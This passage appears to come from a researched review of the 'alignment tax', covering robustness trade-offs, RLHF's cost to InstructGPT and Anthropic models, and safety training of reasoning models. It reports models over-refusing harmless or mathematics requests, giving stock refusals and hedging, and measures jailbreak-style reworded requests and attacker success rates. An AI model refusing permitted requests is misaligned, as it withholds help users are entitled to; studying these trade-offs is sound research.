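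The comparison has other weaknesses, some of which make the gap look smaller and some larger. The accuracies of the ordinary networks come from separate papers and projects with their own training recipes. For ImageNet, Bunzel used ordinary networks trained with an older recipe even where better versions were available, which makes the gap look smaller. About a quarter of the robust models for the main CIFAR-10 test had extra training data, and an ordinary network might have benefited from the same data. The averages also include models from as far back as 2018. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust models have a mean clean accuracy of 93.7%, which is 2.3 points below the 96.0% of a typical matched network.

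Only two of the matched robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by 0.4 points. The theorem by Tsipras and colleagues, which Bunzel cites as showing that the trade-off is inherent, is about the artificial task. The gap persists across many published models, but this is equally consistent with an inherent trade-off and with methods and datasets that are still not good enough. The gap differs greatly between datasets and has narrowed over time, which suggests that much of it is not inherent.

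### Methods that narrow the gap

Two of the strongest entries in Bunzel's collection, both from 2024, modify trained networks instead of training new ones. MixedNUTS combines the outputs of a robust classifier and an ordinary one. Its clean accuracy, about 95.2%, is the highest of the 98 robust models in the main CIFAR-10 test. MeanSparse adjusts a network's internal signals. With the same architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' best model, it reaches 75.3% robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy of 93.6% is almost the same as theirs.

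Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, asked which training pictures need adversarial alteration. They singled out pictures that a network classifies correctly but only just, so that an alteration a tenth of the usual size can change the answer. In experiments on CIFAR-10, weakening the alterations to these borderline pictures during training barely affected the final robustness, and moderate alterations gave better clean accuracy than full ones. Weakening the alterations to the other pictures seriously reduced robustness. Standard adversarial training treats every picture alike, so it loses some clean accuracy to alterations that add almost no robustness.

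Wang and colleagues therefore use weaker alterations on the borderline pictures. They also blend two altered copies of the same picture and train the network so that its output for the blend matches the same blend of its outputs for the unaltered versions. They report better combinations of clean and robust accuracy than four standard methods and 14 more recent ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet. Because the comparison is only with other robust training methods, it shows an improved tradeoff between the two accuracies but doesn't establish that a network can be made robust without losing clean accuracy.

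## Training language models on human feedback

Safety training could harm a wider range of skills in a language model than in an image classifier, because pretraining gives a language model many skills, such as translating or answering questions about a passage. RLHF then trains the model on people's judgements of its answers, which may damage skills that nobody was judging. Most of these experiments use agreement with human preferences as the safety property, and those preferences cover how helpful an answer is as well as how harmless.

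### Where the term came from

The alignment tax began as a claim about how much time alignment adds to an AI project. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *alignment tax* lists a page that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, published in February 2017. His proposition, *aligning adds time*, compares two imagined projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One takes every possible shortcut and produces an unaligned superintelligence. The other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have a better than 25% chance of success. He proposes that the careful project will take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less.

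Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea. Christiano was interested in any tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having a competent one. LessWrong's page on the term includes extra developer time and computation in the tax, as well as lost performance, and treats "safety tax" as a synonym.

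Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, measured the alignment tax in language models. They first tested models without extra training, placing 14 invented conversations with a helpful, polite assistant, about 4,600 words in all, before each request. Small models did worse on language and programming tests with this text, probably because it confused them. Large models did about as well with it as without it.

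### What InstructGPT lost

The best-known measurements come from InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from its language model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 people to write example answers and rank the models' answers. It fine-tuned GPT-3 on the examples and then applied RLHF, with a reward model trained on the rankings. Human evaluators preferred the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion.

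On several standard tests, however, RLHF made the model worse. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and their scores measure how closely an answer matches the reference answer. The translation score measures overlap with a reference translation. In HellaSwag, the model must choose the most sensible continuation of a paragraph, and the score is its accuracy. The figures below are for the largest models, on a scale of 0 to 100. "Few-shot" prompts included some solved examples, and "zero-shot" prompts included none.

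| Test | GPT-3 | SFT only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| French to English, zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
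| HellaSwag, few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| HellaSwag, zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Although some scores fell after RLHF, zero-shot accuracy on RTE, a small test of whether a passage supports a conclusion, rose from 56.3% to 70.4%.

The last column shows the remedy. During reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues also kept training the model on ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data. The full objective was

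$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{SFT}(y|x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{pretrain}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

The first part is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, minus the KL penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned starting model. The second part, weighted by $\gamma$, rewards the model for assigning high probability to pretraining text. Adding the second part barely changed how much people liked the answers, but it doubled the training time because Ouyang and colleagues used eight pretraining examples for every attempt in the reinforcement learning.

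The updates recovered more of the loss on some tests than on others. The few-shot SQuADv2 score recovered completely, and the HellaSwag score ended up above GPT-3's. But on zero-shot DROP, the updates recovered only about 2 of the 14 points lost. The model trained with SFT alone also did badly on DROP, so reinforcement learning is unlikely to be the whole cause.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried strengthening the KL penalty instead of adding pretraining data. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising $\beta$ to 2, a hundred times its usual value, sharply reduced the reward but did not fully restore performance on SQuADv2 and DROP. The penalty acts only on the training prompts, which were mostly requests from OpenAI's customers, whereas pretraining text covers far more of what the model could do before. So a large part of InstructGPT's alignment tax depended on the training data, although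 adding pretraining data did not remove all of it.

### Do larger models avoid the tax?

A month later, Anthropic, another AI company, reported much better results. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote that the answer to whether alignment training compromises capabilities was "an almost-categorical no" for large models.

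Bai and colleagues trained seven models, each about four times the size of the one before, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked to the models and saw two answers at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and chose the more helpful answer, and in others they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful one. The researchers trained preference models on these choices to supply the reward for RLHF. They then compared each model's average accuracy before and after RLHF on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion.

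The smaller models lost accuracy, in some cases severely. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on zero-shot tests and did about as well as before on few-shot ones. No model had between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters, so the idea that the loss disappears at about 10 billion is only a rough interpolation. RLHF also improved the programming ability of models already fine-tuned on code, even though the feedback contained no code.

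Size may not be the only reason for this pattern. Nearly all the feedback concerned answers from 52-billion-parameter models, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favoured large models. A preference model trained on sophisticated answers has seen few like those of a tiny model, so its scores for them may be unreliable. The small models were also harder to train stably. The test format, which listed the possible answers in the question, tended to help large models and hurt small ones, so it may have exaggerated the difference between them.

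InstructGPT is a clear counterexample to any simple rule that size removes the tax. With RLHF alone, its largest model lost the most:

| Few-shot test | Loss at 1.3 billion parameters | Loss at 6 billion | Loss at 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 10.8 | 10.0 | 17.8 |
| DROP | 3.8 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| French to English | 9.7 | 5.5 | 13.4 |

The two groups disagree partly because they used different tests. Bai and colleagues did not include translation, SQuADv2 or DROP in their average. But both groups used HellaSwag, where RLHF alone lowered the score of the largest InstructGPT and raised the scores of Anthropic's two largest models. Anthropic achieved this without pretraining updates and with a KL penalty so weak that Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary. The two companies used different base models, prompts, feedback and test formats, and neither study shows which of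 these mattered. The comparison does show that even a very large model can lose considerable performance after RLHF, and that a model less than a third of its size can avoid a loss on many tests.

### Averaging the weights before and after

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared ways to reduce the alignment tax, using a single small model, OpenLLaMA-3B (about 3 billion parameters). They fine-tuned it on conversations, then trained it on Anthropic's feedback data with a simple form of RLHF. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best one, and they trained the model on these best answers before it wrote the next batch.

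As the reward rose, performance on translation and reading comprehension steadily declined. Performance on common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined too. A developer could stop early to keep more of the old skills, or continue training to get a higher reward. The different stopping points form one trade-off curve between reward and the old skills.

Other remedies give frontiers of their own, which Lin and colleagues traced by varying the strength of each. They penalised changes to the weights, penalised changes to the outputs, restricted training to a small set of added weights, and kept a moving average of the weights during training. All of these reduced forgetting, but they also reduced the reward. The best results came from a method that involves no further training at all. If $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before RLHF and $\theta$ for the weights after it,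 *model averaging* uses

$$\theta_{avg} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

The averaged model is the model before RLHF when $\alpha = 0$ and the model after RLHF when $\alpha = 1$. A weight of 0.2 before RLHF and 0.6 after it becomes 0.4 at $\alpha = 0.5$. Across the settings tested, averaging produced a better frontier than nearly all the other methods, since the averaged model usually kept more of its earlier skills for a given reward.

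This is surprising, since one would expect the average of two networks to be a mediocre compromise. Lin and colleagues explain it in terms of the features, or clues in the input, that the two networks use. Suppose a network follows the majority of three clues, each of which independently points to the right answer 80% of the time. The network is then right 89.6% of the time. Combining it with a network that uses three other such clues for the same task, and breaking ties at random, raises the accuracy to 94.2%. Averaging can help in a similar way when two tasks share useful features, but it helps much less when they share none.

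The early layers of a language model probably contain features that many tasks need, such as good representations of words. Lin and colleagues found that averaging only these layers improved both the reward and the scores on language tests. The fully trained model was therefore not on the frontier, and at least some of its tax was avoidable. They then divided the network into several parts and chose a separate $\alpha$ for each, aiming for the highest reward at a given level of forgetting. They report that this improved the frontier further, and that the benefit extended to Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. The theory concerns simplified classifiers, so it is a plausible but unproven explanation for the results on language models.

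Averaging also did better on two of three benchmarks than mixing pretraining data into RLHF, the remedy that had worked for InstructGPT. Lin and colleagues used up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, but they suggest this was still too little because it covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining data. InstructGPT was trained with a higher ratio and used a different model, so the two results need not conflict. Averaging certainly takes less compute, and developers can use it on a downloaded model without having its pretraining data.

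Lin and colleagues measured the alignment tax relative to a model already fine-tuned on conversations, whereas the InstructGPT comparison started from GPT-3. Their measurement therefore leaves out any skill lost in that first round of fine-tuning. This omission can matter, since in the InstructGPT results supervised fine-tuning alone lowered GPT-3's zero-shot DROP score from 27.5 to 15.8.

Changing the reward is another option. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) tested rewards that score answers differently depending on the type of query. These rewards reduced the performance loss on SuperNI, a large collection of language tasks, and removing the distinction between query types made it clearly worse.

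### Can the tax be negative?

If RLHF makes a model more capable, the alignment tax is negative. Under LessWrong's definition, the best case is a tax of zero, because a developer who loses nothing by aligning a model has no reason to deploy an unaligned one. Supporters of a negative tax hope for better than zero. They argue that companies will build more powerful systems anyway, and that even a company indifferent to safety would adopt a safety technique that also improves performance.

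Real evidence supports their side. Anthropic's larger models improved on standard tests, and customers found InstructGPT far more useful than GPT-3. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike argues that standard tests miss most of this advantage. A pretrained model may be able to answer a question but continue with more questions, because it has not been trained to help the user. Leike, who helped lead the InstructGPT work, thinks most customers would prefer InstructGPT even if OpenAI used a lot of extra computation to get good answers from GPT-3.

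The main objection is that these are gains in helpfulness, and they are counted as gains from safety only because all of RLHF is called "alignment". During training, InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness first. The resulting model usually followed harmful instructions, and when asked for biased and offensive text it produced more toxic text than GPT-3. It was safer than GPT-3 in other respects, writing about 25% fewer toxic passages when told to be respectful and giving truthful and informative answers about twice as often. But neither its better ratings nor its lower test scores measure how much performance a model loses when it is made to refuse harmful requests.

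It would be fairer to compare a model trained only to be helpful with one trained to be both helpful and harmless. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pretrained model scores 60 on some measure of usefulness, the helpful model 72, and the helpful and harmless model 70. Alignment then raises the pretrained model's score by 10 points, but training for harmlessness as well as helpfulness lowers it by 2 points relative to the helpful model.

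Bai and colleagues found that a preference model trained only on helpfulness data did worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, and one trained only on harmlessness data did worse than chance at picking the more helpful one. When they trained models on both and multiplied the weight on harmlessness by ten, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model but only by 1.5% in the largest, so a small conflict remained even there. Larger models can apparently learn to distinguish the two kinds of request and score answers accordingly.

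In the assistants, part of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness came from how Anthropic had collected the data. Some early versions told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. In the harmlessness conversations, crowdworkers had chosen the *more* harmful answer, so the data showed what to avoid but included few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. An assistant could get an excellent score with a stock refusal. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts, and they proposed asking crowdworkers to choose the best answer instead.

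The other objection is that a comparison of test scores leaves out running costs, such as the extra computation an agent needs to check each action for harm. Leike suggests expressing lost performance in the same currency, as the extra computation a model needs to get back to its old score. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on one task in ten and one on the rest, it writes 1.3 answers on average, which is a tax of 30%. (Leike's essay says 40%, but that counts the first answer as an extra.)

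The extra computation a safety method needs at run time can also depend on the algorithm. The 4,600-word prompt that Askell and colleagues used took up more than half of the text their models could handle at once, and the model had to process it for every request. They avoided both problems by training a model without the prompt to match the output probabilities of the original model with it. RLHF likewise changes the weights without increasing the computation needed for each token.

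So the tax can be negative when the baseline is a raw pretrained model. But a company that cares only about usefulness can also use RLHF and tell its labelers to ignore harm, so a negative tax does not make a safe system cheaper to build than an equally capable unsafe one.

### Costs that task scores miss

Leike considers development effort and delay separately from performance. The final training run for the largest InstructGPT used less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. He roughly guesses that the total cost, including researchers, labelers and software, was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. The whole process took about nine months for GPT-3, and by the time he wrote, OpenAI could produce a fairly good model in three months. The effort and delay hardly depend on the size of the model, so they are a smaller share of a large project than of a small one.

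Restrictions on content can also drive customers away without affecting any benchmark. Leike gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Both rivals became more popular, though Leike notes that they also differed from DALL·E 2 in other ways.

RLHF can also make a model's style worse. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the outcome couldn't be predicted accurately and listed several possibilities, even though the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. The researchers suspect that the model learned to hedge because they had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims.

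A more general drawback is that language models produce much less varied outputs after reinforcement learning, as Bai and colleagues noted. To get varied answers for the next round of feedback, they had to deploy several versions of their assistant at once. Their test for gender bias also stopped working properly, because the trained models were over ten times less likely to complete a sentence like "The CEO was a" with a gendered word.

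Variety matters most when there is no single right answer. In the sample of customer requests that Ouyang and colleagues analysed, about 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% asked for the kind of classification or question answering that standard tests mostly measure. An accuracy score would not show the loss to someone who asks for ten story ideas and gets the same one ten times.

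## Teaching reasoning models to refuse

A reasoning model writes out its working, often at great length, before it answers. Developers make one by training an ordinary language model further, either through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as DeepSeek did for R1, or, more cheaply, through supervised fine-tuning on problems with long worked solutions. Either method can greatly raise a model's scores in mathematics and science.

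Reasoning training also weakens a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) put 1,000 harmful questions to Qwen-32B-instruct and to s1.1-32B, a reasoning model made from it. Qwen-32B-instruct gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the questions and s1.1-32B to 60.4%. A developer who did safety training first would therefore lose much of its effect, which is a good reason to do it last. According to Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek trained R1 in this order. But then no later stage can repair any damage that safety training does to the model's reasoning.

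### Short refusals and reasoned refusals

Huang and colleagues measured that damage with two sets of 1,000 harmful questions, each paired with a refusal. They built the first set, DirectRefusal, by putting the same sentence of reasoning before every refusal: "I should not answer this question!" They sampled the second from SafeChain, an existing dataset in which a larger reasoning model had written several paragraphs of reasoning for each question, considering why somebody might ask it, what harm could follow and how to decline politely. They then fine-tuned s1.1-32B on each set for five passes, which took 10 to 15 minutes on eight GPUs.

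The reasoning tests were AIME24 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA (198 multiple-choice science questions at doctoral level) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). The safety test used harmful questions that were not in the training data, and a separate model judged the answers.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
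| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but average accuracy fell by 30.9 points. Reasoning training had added only 22.6 points, and the finished model did worse on all three tests than the ordinary model it came from. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7.1 points, and the model still gave harmful answers almost twice as often as Qwen-32B-instruct.

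Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other reasoning models of the same size, measuring accuracy only on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from 55.6% to 40.4% and its harmful answers from 50.7% to 6.3%. With SafeChain, that model answered two fewer of the 198 questions correctly, but its harmful answers fell only to 42.1%. LIMO-32B's accuracy fell by 14.6 points with DirectRefusal and 8.1 points with SafeChain. The loss from SafeChain brought no gain in safety, since LIMO-32B's harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

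The harmfulness score also counts some fairly mild answers. In one published example, the user asked what "the f word" is in Spanish. The reasoning model gave the correct word, and the judge marked the answer as offensive language. After DirectRefusal, the model refused. So part of the measured gain in safety may come from refusing questions that many people would happily answer.

Huang and colleagues called the loss the safety tax and concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable with this order of training, but SafeChain had reported that training on its data could improve reasoning on some tests. The experiments show a large loss in three models from one kind of training. However, the training data contained only harmful questions, so it didn't exercise the models' other skills. OpenAI had reduced a similar loss in InstructGPT by mixing in pretraining text. DeepSeek's own last stage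 of training used reinforcement learning and aimed to improve reasoning along with safety, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to such training.

### Text unlike the model's own

A later hypothesis is that the damage comes from training a model on text it would not have written itself. If the model would almost never write such text, supervised fine-tuning has to change its weights a lot, which may affect how it solves mathematics problems. There was a hint of this in the earlier results, where a DeepSeek model had written the reasoning in SafeChain and the DeepSeek-based model lost the least accuracy from training on it.

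Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the idea by rewriting the safety data. Their method, DGR, has three steps:

1. The model that is going to receive the safety training rewrites the working and the refusal in each example in its own words.
2. A filter rejects any rewrite that runs past 5,000 tokens or that talks about the task of rewriting. The original text then takes its place.
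3. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning follows, with the same settings as before.

They applied DGR to DirectRefusal and two other datasets of about the same size. STAR-1 contains long reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 that cites a safety policy. R1-ACT has a fixed pattern in which the model first classifies a request as harmful or harmless, and 100 of its 959 requests are harmless. The model was s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B. In the table, reasoning accuracy is averaged over four tests, and safe answers are averaged over three sets of harmful requests. The harmful questions in the last column come from the same source as those in the 2025 study.

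| Safety data | Reasoning accuracy | Safe answers | Harmful answers, 2025 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 38.3% | 55.1% |
| DirectRefusal, original | 18.5% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7% | 96.3% | 1.9% |
| STAR-1, original | 40.7% | 98.4% | 17.1% |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1% | 98.1% | 4.8% |
| R1-ACT, original | 21.1% | 98.4% | 40.0% |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3% | 98.4% | 39.9% |

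The comparison is cleanest for R1-ACT, because both safety measures stayed practically the same while rewriting recovered 21.2 of the 36.7 points of accuracy lost. With DirectRefusal, rewriting recovered 30.2 of 39.3 points, but the share of safe answers fell by about 3 points, so a small part of the recovery may reflect weaker safety training. With STAR-1, rewriting recovered only 3.4 of 17.1 points, perhaps because a reasoning model had already written STAR-1's reasoning, which left less to correct. In all three cases, the model remained between 9 and 16 points less accurate than before safety training.

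The absolute scores should be read with some caution. On MMLU-Pro, the one of the four tests that broadly covers knowledge and reasoning, s1.1-7B scored 28.7%, half the 57.4% of the ordinary Qwen model of the same size. Xie and colleagues limited the working and answer together to 5,000 tokens, which may have cut off some long solutions.

Training the larger model, s1.1-32B, on the original DirectRefusal lowered its average reasoning accuracy from 68.4% to 47.0%, while training it on the rewritten version lowered accuracy to 60.1%. The share of safe answers again differed by about 3 points on average, and by almost 10 points on WildJailbreak, the hardest of the three safety tests, with the rewritten version producing the less safe model.

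In one run, Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on the rewritten DirectRefusal with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights to save memory. The model answered safely 98.7% of the time and averaged 59.2% on reasoning, slightly more than before safety training. As with the invented model D, this single result is enough to show that safety training need not reduce reasoning performance, at least on these tests.

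It doesn't show how much the rewriting contributed. With the original data, the QLoRA run left safety unchanged, and five of its eight scores matched the untrained model's to the first decimal place, including one from a test with 12,032 questions. Either the training hardly changed the model, or some of the reported scores are the untrained model's.

### How closely the loss followed the gap

Xie and colleagues also tried to measure the gap directly by comparing the trained model's answers to MATH500 with the original model's, using several measures of shared wording and meaning. As they increased the number of original DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, the answers grew less similar and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. They then kept the total at 600 and replaced some of the examples with rewritten ones. As they replaced more of the examples, similarity rose on most measures and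 accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%.

These trends are in the predicted direction, but Xie and colleagues report no correlation coefficient for them. The two experiments also seem to share a condition, 600 original examples. Accuracy in that condition was 16.4% in one experiment and 29.0% in the other, so the results may vary a good deal between runs.

A more serious problem is that the similarity scores come from the trained model's answers to mathematics problems. If a model can no longer solve those problems, for whatever reason, its answers will differ from its earlier ones, so low similarity may be a result of the damage rather than its cause.

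The rewriting experiment is better evidence, because Xie and colleagues changed the data and accuracy changed too. But rewriting changes the variety of the data as well as its style. DirectRefusal repeats one sentence of reasoning 1,000 times, whereas the rewritten version varies it, with sentences such as "For safety, I must not answer this question." Xie and colleagues found that models trained on the original data gave the stock refusal even to harmless requests, which they said explained the low overlap in wording on MATH500. If that is right, some of the lost "reasoning accuracy" came from models that refused to attempt a mathematics problem rather than reasoned badly about it. More varied refusals might have prevented this even in a style foreign to the model.

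Using much less data might also reduce the loss in performance. Training s1.1-7B on 10 examples from STAR-1 produced 98.2% safe answers, about the same as training on all 1,000, while 10 examples from DirectRefusal produced 89.3%. Xie and colleagues infer that the model can already identify harmful requests and that safety training mostly activates this ability. However, on a test of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the model trained on 10 STAR-1 examples answered only 30.2%, compared with 49.2% after training on the full set and 100% before any safety training.

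### Training on answers as the model writes them

DGR's examples stay the same throughout training, so they match the model less and less as its weights change. In *on-policy* training, the model writes new answers at every step and learns from those. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) applied this to requests reworded to get past a model's refusals.

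Their method starts with two copies of the same model. One copy stays frozen and receives the plain harmful request, which it would normally refuse. The other copy receives the reworded request and writes an answer. The frozen copy writes nothing, but calculates how probable each token of that answer would be as a reply to the plain request. For token $y_t$, the difference is

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

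where $\pi_\theta$ is the copy in training, $\pi_T$ is the frozen copy, $\tilde{x}$ is the reworded request and $x$ is the plain one. Suppose the model in training begins an instruction for a crime with a word to which it gives a probability of 0.8, and the frozen copy gives that word 0.1. The difference is $\log 8$, or about 2.1, and training makes the word less likely. Where the copies agree, the difference is zero and nothing changes. The model thus learns to answer the reworded request as it would already have answered the plain one.

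The comparison method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), has the same goal but uses supervised fine-tuning. The original model writes its refusals to the plain requests once, and the model being trained learns to give the same refusals to the reworded requests. Han and colleagues trained three models with each method on 100 harmful requests. They then trained a separate attacker against each model and measured how often the attacker succeeded on requests it had not seen. IFEval, the last test in the table, measures how well a model follows precise instructions.

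| Model and training | Successful attacks | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, BCT | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, on-policy | 0.0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, BCT | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, on-policy | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
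| gpt-oss-20b, before | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, BCT | 0.0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, on-policy | 0.0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, BCT and on-policy training both stopped every attack. BCT reduced accuracy to single digits on GPQA and MATH-500, while on-policy training lowered it by 5.0 points on GPQA and 2.2 on MATH-500. On the two Qwen models, on-policy training produced safer models than BCT did, and they were at least as capable on nearly every test.

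Poor reasoning alone can't explain a score of 3.5% on GPQA, because guessing among the four options would give about 25%. The model must usually have failed to give a usable answer, and Han and colleagues report that it refused far too much. Faulty data could also have contributed. In a related experiment, the team found that supervised fine-tuning made the same model collapse when some examples left out the reasoning, because the model learned to skip its own. The collapse went away when they removed those examples.

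The training settings also favoured the new method. BCT's learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, was ten times as high, and on gpt-oss-20b BCT made nine passes through the data while the new method made five. Some of the damage may therefore come from overly aggressive training. The related experiment, in which models were trained not to agree with a user's wrong answer, is fairer on this point because the learning rates were closer together. Supervised fine-tuning still lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on the three tests by 15 to 35 points, while on-policy training kept them within about 7 points of the original scores.

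BCT's results also complicate the hypothesis behind DGR. BCT trains a model on refusals it wrote itself, so their style is already familiar to it, yet the losses were severe. One could reply that the model would not write anything like these refusals in answer to the *reworded* request. Even so, a familiar style alone evidently does not protect a model's reasoning.

On-policy training did not always come close to preserving performance, either. Qwen3-8B lost 19.2 points on GPQA and 21.6 on MATH-500, which is hard to reconcile with the "minimal" degradation in the paper's title. On-policy training is also slower, because the model has to generate new answers throughout training. The three BCT runs took about 20 minutes in total and the three on-policy runs about 16 hours, though partly on different hardware. Han and colleagues did not compare their method with other kinds of reinforcement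 learning.

### Rewarding the model for reasoning about safety

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models on safety and reasoning together. The SAVeR² method begins with supervised fine-tuning on only 100 examples, which teach the model to assess a request before answering. In the main stage, the model answers harmful requests, and GPT-4o scores each answer on four criteria: whether the reasoning assesses the danger, whether the whole response is free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether the answer offers useful safe advice. Sun and colleagues call these rewards verifiable, but they come from a language model rather than a program that can check facts. Human graders agreed with GPT-4o on 90–94% of the scores.

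The training also includes mathematics, programming and other tasks with answers that can be checked. Each step therefore produces two gradients, $g_s$ for safety and $g_r$ for reasoning. A gradient shows how the error would change if each weight increased slightly, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If the inner product of the two gradients is negative, a small step that reduces the safety error will increase the reasoning error. SAVeR² then removes the conflicting part. With a dot for the inner product, the corrected safety gradient is

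$$g_s' = g_s + \frac{|g_s \cdot g_r|}{g_r \cdot g_r}\, g_r$$

With two weights, let $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_s = (-1, 2)$. The gradients conflict over the first weight, so the corrected safety gradient is $(0, 2)$, which changes only the second weight. Sun and colleagues prove that any remaining tax is then limited by terms that depend on the square of the step size. The guarantee covers the kind of reasoning tasks included in the training, and it allows a small loss.

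They tested three models that DeepSeek made by training smaller Qwen models. They measured capability as the average score on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge.

| Model size | Safe answers on WildJailbreak, before | After | Capability, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.0% | 98.0% | 45.9% | 47.4% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 98.4% | 65.5% | 64.8% |
| 14 billion | 56.0% | 100.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% |

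By this measure the tax is close to zero on average, but performance fell on some tests. On a programming test with 166 problems, the 7-billion-parameter model solved ten fewer than before.

The gradient correction is probably only part of the reason the method preserves performance. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 1.2 points lower on the programming test. Without any reasoning tasks in the training, the losses were 2.5 and 3.6 points. These losses are small compared with the 30-point losses from DirectRefusal. Reinforcement learning itself may harm a model's other skills less than supervised fine-tuning does.

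The starting model may also matter. Supervised fine-tuning on STAR-1 lowered the reasoning score of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by only 4.0 points in Sun and colleagues' tests, but it lowered the score of s1.1-7B by 17.1 points in the DGR study. DeepSeek-R1 generated the reasoning in STAR-1, so the text may have been more similar to what a DeepSeek model already produces, which would fit the hypothesis about foreign text. The two studies used different reasoning tests and training settings, so the comparison is only suggestive.

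SAVeR² also made the model refuse more harmless requests, which the mathematics and programming scores do not measure. Before safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 5% of harmless requests on three tests of over-refusal. The safety figures in the main results match those of a version that refused 48%. When Sun and colleagues added harmless requests to the training data, the refusal rate fell to 22%, but safe answers on WildJailbreak also fell, from 98.4% to 95.6%.

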